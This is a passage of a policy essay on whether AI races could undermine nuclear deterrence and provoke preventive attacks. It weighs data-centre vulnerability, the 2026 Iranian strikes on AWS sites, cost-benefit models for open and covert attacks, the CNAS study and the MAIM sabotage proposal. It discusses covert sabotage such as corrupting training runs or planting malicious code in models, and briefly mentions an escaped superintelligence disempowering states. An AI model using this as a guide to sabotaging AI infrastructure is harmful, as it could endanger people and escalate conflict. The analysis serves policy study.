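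Rivals could, however, erode an advantage in AI. Spies could steal a model or the methods behind it, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, expecting to put the technology to better use. Weisiger expects rivals to find countermeasures. In Ukraine, for example, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting.

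Adoption also takes time. An AI system might design an excellent weapon in a week, but people would still have to build factories, test the weapon, train with it and change their plans. Mueller expects major armed forces and economies to need more than a few years to integrate AGI. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. If a rival stayed seven months behind in AI, then for the last 29 of those 36 months it would have models at least as good as those available when the project began.

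That calculation is too favourable to the follower in one respect, because a country that obtains an equally good model may have far fewer chips to run it on. American laboratories have a large advantage in computing power, so the leader could do much more military research with the same AI. But missiles, submarines and satellites still have to be built in factories, and China is very good at manufacturing. A lead in models alone would probably not last long enough to overturn nuclear deterrence, though a lead that also included chips and automated factories might.

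### What follows for preventive attack

If deterrence holds, losing the AI race is much less frightening. The loser might have to accept worse terms on trade or territory, but it could still punish an attempt to destroy it. In the bargaining model, its nuclear weapons limit how bad peace can become. In the worked example with a very destructive war, the declining state attacked only when its survival was also at risk. Nuclear deterrence also makes an open attack on the leader's AI programme extremely dangerous, though covert sabotage could still be tempting.

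If deterrence is eroding, the lagging state has a reason to act while its weapons still work. Pimpale argues that sabotage would help only if it came before the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems. But the lagging state could also build more missiles, submarines and decoys. That would usually be much safer than attacking a nuclear power, so a preventive attack would make sense only if the state could not repair its deterrent as fast as AI was undermining it. Erosion also makes it less dangerous for the leader to attack the lagging state's AI programme to preserve its own lead, because the lagging state is less able to retaliate.

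A mistaken belief that deterrence is eroding could have many of the same effects as actual erosion. Governments might enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching missiles on warning. Horowitz (2026) expects states that lack confidence in their second strike to be more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if a leader believes the odds have improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

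The lagging state might also attack the leader's data centres to prevent a breakthrough that would never have happened. The leader would have difficulty reassuring its rival, because a country cannot easily prove that it does not know where another country's submarines are.

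## Whether an attack could stop an AI programme, and at what cost

Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. An AI programme depends on data centres, electricity, a supply of new chips, trained models, algorithms and people, and no single building holds all of them. An attacker could disable some of these for a year or two. Models and algorithms are much harder to destroy because they are easy to copy.

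### What an attacker could destroy, and how fast it would come back

Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023 and had the first building running 20 months later. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that new data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build in Inner Mongolia and 18 to 24 months in the United States. Rebuilding a destroyed site from scratch would probably take one to two years. A country could recover faster by filling buildings that were already under construction, if it had the chips.

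A single site also holds only a small part of a country's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which Horinger has about 3%. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than two-fifths of ChinaTalk's figure for China. But the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so even Colossus 2 has no more than about a tenth of the American total.

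Epoch AI estimates that three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had less than 4 million of those 16 million H100-equivalents. After an attack, the US government could order cloud companies to give a damaged laboratory chips that had been serving other customers. An attacker would therefore have to hit many sites to stop American AI development rather than just hurt one company.

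Cutting power to a data centre stops it but does not damage its chips. Utilities can often restore power within days, although large transformers can take years to replace. Világgazdaság reports that some Chinese projects can also connect directly to their own power station, which makes them less dependent on the national grid.

The supply of new chips is the most concentrated part of all. TSMC in Taiwan does nearly all the most advanced manufacturing, and two of the three main makers of memory chips are South Korean, as Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) points out. Replacing their factories would take years. But the rival's existing chips would keep running, and an attacker that bombed Taiwan or South Korea would start a war with a third country and damage its own economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in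 the chip supply chain.

China makes some AI chips itself, and could recover fairly quickly from the loss of one site but very slowly from the loss of most of them. The Horinger site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. ChinaTalk expects Huawei to produce 300,000 to 600,000 of these chips this year, so replacing Horinger's would take two to four months of production. Replacing all of China's AI hardware with them would take more than five years at the current rate.

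A trained model is a set of files, and a laboratory can keep copies in several places. It also saves copies during training, so if an attack destroys a data centre in the middle of a training run, the laboratory may lose only the work done since the last copy. Algorithms are even harder to eliminate because they exist in people's heads as well as in code. Rivals often obtain them too. ChinaTalk lists spies, research blogs and San Francisco house parties among the routes by which American methods reach China.

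A large laboratory could survive the loss of several skilled researchers because their knowledge overlaps, although nobody can copy them and most of the best ones work in a few cities. AI is also taking over some of their work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August, and that Anthropic counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. These agents are easy to copy, but they need chips to run.

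### Whether destroying hardware would stop progress

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. If so, an attacker that destroyed hardware would miss the main source of improvement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

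That is not much computing by current standards. Horinger's theoretical peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. At a third of that speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Training would take longer in practice, because much of it needs slower, more precise arithmetic and Huawei's chips may not handle such a large job well. Even so, a country could lose nearly all its data centres and still have enough hardware to train a model of this kind, if it knew how, though the best models may need more. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that the figure undermines agreements based on monitoring computing power, but a commenter there points out that "most" models may not include Anthropic's strongest.

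Better methods still require chips. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which also takes a lot of computing. Researchers need chips to test new ideas too. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives this as one reason why, by its estimates, AI speeds up engineering work by 60% but overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

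An attack on hardware probably would not stop a rival from training models about as good as today's, but it could slow the search for better ones. It is hard to say by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even when viewed from inside Anthropic. A foreign intelligence agency would have less evidence to work with.

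A rough calculation shows how long the loss of hardware alone would delay a programme. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a laboratory that loses a big share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every seven months, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that the largest single site has grown since 2024. Losing half its chips would set the country back seven months, and losing 90% would set it back nearly two years. Losing Horinger would set China back about nine days. These delays would be longer if Chinese capacity is growing more slowly, as the chip shortage suggests. Even so, a strike on one or two famous sites would achieve very little, and an attack large enough to cause a long delay would look like the start of a war.

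### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

There is now some evidence of what happens when a state bombs large commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing near it. AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that one can fail without the others, but Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. The water used to put out fires caused some of the damage.

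Repairs have been slow. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted at the end of April and that Amazon expected recovery to take several months. A second zone in Bahrain failed the same month, taking that whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many of them using backups.

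Iran carried out the strikes in retaliation during a war, not to prevent a shift in power. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard warned that 18 American companies in the Gulf were "legitimate targets" because of their suspected support for American intelligence, communications technology and AI, according to the Asia Society. The Guard also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls this the first time anyone had targeted data centres in war, but the Middle East Institute says that Russia and Ukraine had both done so from the start of their war.

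The attacks show that drones can disable a modern data centre for more than half a year, and that spreading work across several nearby buildings is not enough protection. They are much weaker evidence about frontier training, because the AWS and Oracle sites were, according to Epoch AI, non-AI data centres. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a huge site under construction for OpenAI, but had not hit it as of April. A laboratory that lost a training cluster could restore its models from backups, as AWS's customers did with their data. To continue training them, however, it would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to find at short notice than ordinary cloud servers.

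The strikes may do more harm to AI in the Gulf by frightening investors than through physical damage. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI has still not signed a lease for its share of a large Emirati site, and that officials have hinted at building underground. A great power could not expect the same effect on a rival determined to build AI at home.

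### Covert sabotage, cyberattack and open attack

IAPS ranks possible Chinese attacks on American AI by severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, and thinks the more severe ones are much less likely. No state is publicly known to have used any of these attacks to set back a leading AI laboratory, so the estimated delays in this comparison are rough guesses.

| Method | Likely delay | Attribution | Risk of escalation |
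|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Days or weeks if the victim notices quickly, possibly months if it does not | Often uncertain and hard to prove in public | Low, unless it spreads to power or military systems |
| Covert physical sabotage | Weeks or months at each site | Uncertain at first, but a series of incidents would point to the rival | Moderate, and much higher if people die |
| Open kinetic attack | One to two years at each destroyed site | Almost immediate | High |

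A cyberattack that simply shut down a training run would achieve little, because the laboratory could restart from a saved copy. Secretly corrupting the work could delay the laboratory much longer and might also leave it unable to trust its own models. IAPS suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which might stop the United States from using the models for sensitive military work. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

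Covert physical sabotage is harder to repeat, because ten data-centre fires in a month could not be explained as accidents the way one fire could. An attacker that wants a longer delay has to arrange more incidents, which makes its role harder to hide. In a tense period, a government might also blame a real accident on its rival and retaliate.

An open attack would be far more dangerous. Tennessee and Inner Mongolia are both deep inside nuclear-armed countries, and early-warning systems cannot show whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Even if the victim guessed correctly that the missile was conventional, it might see the strike as an attack on its whole economy. IAPS warns that China might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than it intended.

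The victim could also retaliate against the attacker's data centres, which would hurt China much more than the United States. A million H100-equivalents is more than a third of China's total but less than a tenth of the United States'. China therefore has a good reason not to start such an exchange. But if the United States attacked first, China could not do equal damage by destroying the same number of chips, and might choose targets such as military bases or satellites instead.

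### When an attack would be worth the risk

An attack pays only if

*s* × *L* > *C* + *w* × *M*

where *s* is the chance of success and *L* is the loss that success would avoid. *C* is the direct cost of the attack, including sanctions and limited retaliation. *M* is the cost of a major war, and *w* is how much the attack raises the chance of one compared with waiting.

Suppose a major war does 100 units of harm, and a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's AI programme will lead to a defeat just as bad. *L* is then 50. The other numbers here are invented, but they reflect the differences between an open attack and a covert one.

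| | Chance of success | Direct cost | Added chance of war | Total cost | Benefit if success ends the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 60% | 1 | 20% | 21 | 30 |
| Covert attack | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 10 |

Both attacks are worthwhile on these numbers. If the government puts the chance of defeat at only 20%, the benefits fall to 12 and 4, and only the covert attack remains worthwhile. The open attack is worthwhile only if *L* is above 35, and the covert attack only if *L* is above 3.

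These calculations assume that a successful attack would end the programme for good, which is unrealistic because the models and algorithms would probably survive. If success only delays the programme, it avoids a fraction *f* of the loss, and the condition becomes *s* × *f* × *L* > *C* + *w* × *M*. With *L* back at 50, a successful open attack has to avoid at least 70% of the loss to meet this condition, and a covert one at least 6%.

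The share of the loss that a delay avoids depends on what happens afterwards. If the rival resumes its work and reaches the same position six months late, the attacker has only postponed its defeat. For a government that values next year 10% less than this year, that postponement is worth about 5% of the loss, so neither attack is worthwhile.

A delay is worth far more if it lets the attacker reach transformative AI first. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that Anthropic thinks it is six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese companies. Suppose China considers every lead in that range equally likely and cares only about who is first. The chance that a delay is long enough then rises steadily from zero at six months to certainty at twelve. On the numbers above, an open attack would have to delay American AI by more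 than ten months to be worthwhile, and a covert one by more than six, which it would rarely manage.

By attacking, China would also damage a source of its own progress, because its laboratories learn so much from American ones. They could still learn from existing American models, but few new ones would appear, so catching up might take longer than the current gap suggests.

A state that gains only a few months may also have to attack again. If each open attack carries a 20% chance of war, three attacks carry a 49% chance in total. Later attacks would probably be less effective, because the victim would have moved its most important work to better protected or more hidden sites.

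The added chance of war is the least certain number, and small mistakes about it matter most when war would be very costly. If a major war cost 1,000 instead of 100, the open attack would be worthwhile only if it added less than 3% to the chance of war, even if it could end the programme. A covert attack leaves more room for error, but underestimating the chance of war can still make it a bad choice. In the original example, it costs 0.6 and brings a benefit of 10. If the victim discovers who was responsible and the real chance of war is 10% instead of 0.5%, the cost rises to 10.1. The attack then costs more than it gains, even though the government thought it was taking almost no risk.

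## Who would attack, and what leaders would have to believe

Leaders making that calculation would have to guess how much they stood to lose, whether an attack would work and how the rival would respond, and they would act on those guesses even if they were badly wrong. Who would attack therefore depends largely on which government comes to hold the beliefs needed to choose war.

### Four judgements that leaders would have to make

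Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for assessing when the prospect of AGI might lead a state to attack. The newsletter Import AI lists its four variables:

- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available methods of attack would work
- what those methods would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

They find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also think the change will be fast and the first country to build AGI will keep its advantage.

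The fourth variable matters because the more likely leaders think war is anyway, the less risk an attack seems to add. Suppose an open attack carries a 25% chance of a major war. If leaders think war is only 5% likely without the attack, the attack adds 20 percentage points, the figure used in the earlier example. If they think war is 20% likely anyway, it adds only 5. With the other numbers unchanged, the total expected harm from attacking falls from 21 to 6, and the loss that would justify an attack falls from 35 to 10. Moltke's belief that war was unavoidable probably affected his advice in a similar way.

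A war over Taiwan could also make the consequences of attacking AI facilities seem less severe. Oscar Delaney of IAPS thinks that attacks on American soil would look less outlandish if the United States and China were already at war.

### Whether the leader or the laggard would attack

Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their May 2025 working paper compares preventive wars. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks, a term that also covers sabotaging a rival's programme without starting a war. Both versions conclude that war is improbable.

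A monopolist would plausibly be more likely to attack than a laggard, because it would have seen what AGI can do, whereas a laggard would have to act on a forecast. The monopolist might also be able to use AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself. A laggard would probably be attacking a stronger state, and Levy found that states rarely do this for preventive reasons.

But a monopolist also has less to fear in the short run, and it may hope to stay ahead by using AGI to build better AI. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking, but it had four years to decide. With today's lead over China, an American monopoly on AGI might last only about seven months.

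Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack the leader's AI programme, because Russia has little hope of catching up.

### How a race could provoke an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual assumptions behind racing to superintelligence also give reason to expect an attack. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If these assumptions are right, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it is finished.

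Katzke and Futerman argue only that anyone confident enough that superintelligence would bring such an advantage to race for it should expect rivals to believe the same. They do not claim that this belief is correct. They point out that superintelligence would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement, and that it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

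A rival might risk attacking a nuclear power if it hoped to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Massive retaliation would not be certain, because the United States would also want to avoid a full nuclear war. If a limited attack could remove the American lead, the rival might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a state can race without a significant risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions:

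1. **Its rivals do not understand the importance of superintelligence.** Katzke and Futerman reply that this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. But the case for racing does not quite need that assumption. China could develop very powerful AI for commercial reasons without expecting it to overturn the military balance. The United States would then have a reason to race, and China would see no reason to attack.
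2. **It can keep the project secret.** They think this is probably impossible because the project would be so large. That is true of the data centres, but much less true of what the models inside them can do. A rival might know all about the buildings and still misjudge how close the project was to success.
3. **Its rivals think they can win the race.** This requires a close contest in which nobody is sure of victory. The present gap leaves China some hope of winning. American limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap, which would also weaken one of China's reasons not to attack.

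Even if none of these conditions holds, Katzke and Futerman have shown only that a rival would have a motive to attack. It might do better to steal the leading models, build more nuclear weapons or offer a deal.

They themselves think a deal is possible, because they see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers that neither race, and races only if it expects the other to. In that case, states could avoid a race if they could check that their rivals were holding back.

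### What China would have to believe

Delaney divides the argument for expecting Chinese attacks on American AI into premises and gives each a probability. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowered he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.

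Together these imply a 42% chance that China carries out attacks with that much effect. Delaney's third premise is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He also gives that a 60% chance, so the chance of all three is about 25%.

Delaney's 42% includes cyberattacks and sabotage that never lead to war, so it doesn't directly conflict with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is improbable. His figure for the second premise still seems too high, because it would be hard to cause a six-month delay covertly, and an open attack would be far more dangerous for China.

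There are also good reasons to doubt that China will see the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough could take China by surprise. Spies could tell Chinese leaders how American projects were progressing, but not what an unprecedented technology would do to the balance of power.

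A sudden breakthrough might also leave China no time to respond, although Delaney thinks China would probably have enough time if the transition lasted months or years.

Chinese scepticism is not universal. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* describes an article on AGI and warfare that Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote for the armed forces' newspaper. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The article is evidence that senior military academics take AGI seriously, but much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders expect American AGI to remove them from power. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities but does not guide AI development in China the way it does in Silicon Valley.

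Even leaders who took the danger seriously might rely on copying American models, as Mueller suggests, instead of attacking. They might feel safe while the gap between public models stayed small, then become alarmed if China's shortage of chips began to matter more.

Chinese leaders would also have to judge what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. Delaney expects them to distrust American promises, partly because the United States has overthrown or tried to overthrow other governments. But he points out that disempowering China might not be worth the trouble even for a vastly stronger United States. Doing so would divert resources from a booming American economy and sacrifice trade with China. It would also put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

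Missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI facilities would depart radically from how great powers normally treat each other. Delaney thinks Chinese institutions might not change their thinking in time, although he notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

### Hidden progress and uncertain intelligence

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Governments have badly misjudged their rivals' technology before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but the United States was ahead. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans who expect China to win the AI race if the United States slows down are misjudging China's capabilities.

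In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain how secrecy can lead to war. In their model, a state chooses whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may invest anyway, so its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it has done so.

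Intelligence can deter a secret programme even when detection is far from certain. As a simplified example, suppose a state would spend 10 on the programme, gain 100 if it succeeded and lose 100 if it were attacked. Suppose also that its rival attacks only if it detects the programme. The state then does better not to start the programme if the chance of detection is above 45%.

Below that level, the rival has to decide whether to attack when it has found no evidence of a secret programme. Suppose it would lose 20 by attacking, but would avoid a loss of 50 if the programme existed. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of a programme is above 40%. The actual chance ends up close to 40%, because if it were higher the rival would always attack, and if it were lower the rival would never attack and the state would be tempted to start a programme. At that threshold, six out of ten attacks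 made without evidence hit a state that has no secret programme.

Such mistakes become more common when attackers have less to lose. If an attacker lost only 5 by attacking, the threshold would fall to 10%, and nine out of ten attacks made at that threshold would hit an innocent state. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that are not arming, and they use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Governments would lose much less by covertly sabotaging AI programmes than by fighting a war like that, so they might do it on very thin evidence.

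The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States and China are both developing AI openly, so each knows the other has a programme and has to guess only how far it has got. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) fits this situation better. In their model, one state works towards a nuclear weapon while another gets imperfect information about its progress. The watching state can tolerate the programme while success seems distant, but it may attack once it believes success is near. Because its estimates can be wrong, it may attack a programme that is going badly or fail to stop one that is about to succeed.

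Leaders can respond differently to the same intelligence because they started with different beliefs. Suppose an intelligence agency reports a breakthrough in 90% of cases where there has been one and 10% of cases where there hasn't. Leaders who thought a breakthrough was 5% likely should raise their estimate to 32% after one report, while leaders who began at 20% should raise theirs to 69%. If both would attack once their estimate reached 40%, only the leaders who began at 20% would attack.

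A second independent report would bring the first group to 81%. In practice, two reports may come from the same mistaken source, or from analysts who share an assumption, as American analysts did when they expected China's first bomb to use plutonium.

### Whether speed or uncertainty is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that if uncertainty makes governments attack by mistake, reaching AGI quickly might be safer than spending decades unsure who is close to it. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do or how they would respond to a threat. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

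Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises safer once it exists. Its simulations could help leaders predict how sanctions or a blockade would affect a rival, and how the rival would interpret them. If rival governments used similar simulations, their expectations might converge.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. Competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. They used to hold some models back for months before release, but by 2025 they were describing outside tests that lasted only days or weeks. Brundage expects fast progress to disrupt economies, domestic politics and international security at once, which would make crises likely. He warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

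A shorter transition reduces the total risk of war only if the annual risk does not rise too much. A 1% annual risk adds up to about 18% over 20 years. If the transition took four years, the annual risk would have to stay below about 5% for the total to be lower. A faster shift gives governments less time to make concessions, check intelligence or repair their deterrents, so the annual risk could easily rise above that.

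Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published tests, computing use and other signs. She accepts that a state might gain an advantage by hiding its progress while its rival was open, and that authoritarian states might be especially reluctant to share information. Speed would make progress even harder to follow if companies and governments became more secretive as the race got closer. Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous, but transparency would reduce that danger much more reliably than speed would.

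Kreps's timetable also looks too slow. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That date may prove too early, since AI agents still failed about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. But the recent pace of progress makes a long, slow approach to AGI less likely than it seemed when Kreps was writing.

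### Whether to tell leaders how powerful AI could become

If preventive attack depends on leaders believing that AI will transform the balance of power, people who persuade them of this might make an attack more likely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes this in Import AI as a trap for people who work on AI policy. Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that informing policymakers carries a risk, though keeping them ignorant sounds absurd.

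Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, also warns in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the temptation to start a war may grow as governments realise that AGI could bring a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. He calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and says it is taking hold in capitals around the world.

Recent American policy offers some evidence of how leaders act on such ideas. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. This belief led to economic pressure rather than an attack, as the United States tried to slow China by limiting its access to chips. But the United States was ahead, and its officials might have considered more dangerous measures if they had thought China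 was about to win.

Leaving leaders uninformed is also risky, because they would probably learn about AI's power eventually, perhaps during a crisis and from an intelligence report they had no time to check. Leaders who had thought about the subject for years would be better able to recognise a false alarm. They could also protect their nuclear forces or negotiate before an attack seemed their only option.

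What leaders learn matters as well as how much. A government that hears only that the winner of the race will dominate the world has a reason both to race and to fear a rival's success. If it also learns that its own superintelligence might escape its control, it has a reason to slow down. But Delaney points out that an escaped American superintelligence could disempower China too, so Chinese leaders who understood this would have one more reason to interfere. The safest message to leaders would also include the evidence that nuclear deterrence may survive and that an attack might gain only a few months.

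### An American study of how to stop Chinese AGI

This kind of discussion became much more public in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, which considers what the United States could do if China were about to develop AGI or had already done so. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and does not forecast its arrival.

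Stokes discusses several options, including sabotaging the leading state's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* reports his argument that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. He describes kinetic attacks as the last option, because they are the most dangerous and carry the greatest risk of escalation. Conventional weapons could destroy data centres, but bombing them would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

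None of Stokes's nine recommendations calls for an attack on China, though TechRadar's headline gives the impression that he wants the United States to bomb it. The closest is for the government to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China gets it first, and creating diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. He does not think AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

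Still, Stokes treats military action as an option that officials should study in advance. If such a study examined the consequences of attacking as carefully as the targets, it could make an attack less likely, as Robert Johnson's work on the Chinese bomb did in 1963 and 1964. But it could also give a future president a ready-made plan when there was little time to consider alternatives.

A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reacted angrily, calling talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It emphasised CNAS's close links to the US government and warned that the think tank's ideas could become official policy. A newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. But Chinese officials who already expect a conflict with the United States could easily take the study as confirmation, even though it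 does not recommend an attack.

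## Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance

The CNAS study treated sabotage of Chinese AI as an option for officials to examine. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published earlier, in March 2025, proposed that the United States and China openly threaten such sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project before it succeeds.

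### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state building superintelligence would threaten other states because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore rather wreck the project than wait for the result. A government that understood this would expect to lose its investment, so it would have little reason to begin.

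The sabotage threats proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* are meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all those copies made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

States could respond at five levels of severity:

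1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies break into a developer's messages, devices and buildings to learn what it is doing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers steal the model, corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Attackers delete code or disable a data centre's power or cooling.
4. **Kinetic attack.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or the power stations that serve them.
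5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary.

The paper presents MAIM as both a description of the world and a policy. It states that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, but elsewhere it says only that states are approaching it. An accompanying TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more cautious still and says that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage". The cautious version is easier to defend. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

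The policy is a set of measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would explain the ladder of responses to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would build data centres far from cities, prevent smugglers from supplying chips to rogue regimes, and improve their cyberattacks to reduce the need for missiles. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems, could check whether a site was training a dangerous model without revealing the site's other secrets.

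States would also agree not to bury or fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
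|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance |
| Threat | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the capability exists |
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | Spies or inspectors have to judge a project's progress |
| Effect of carrying out the threat | Near-certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
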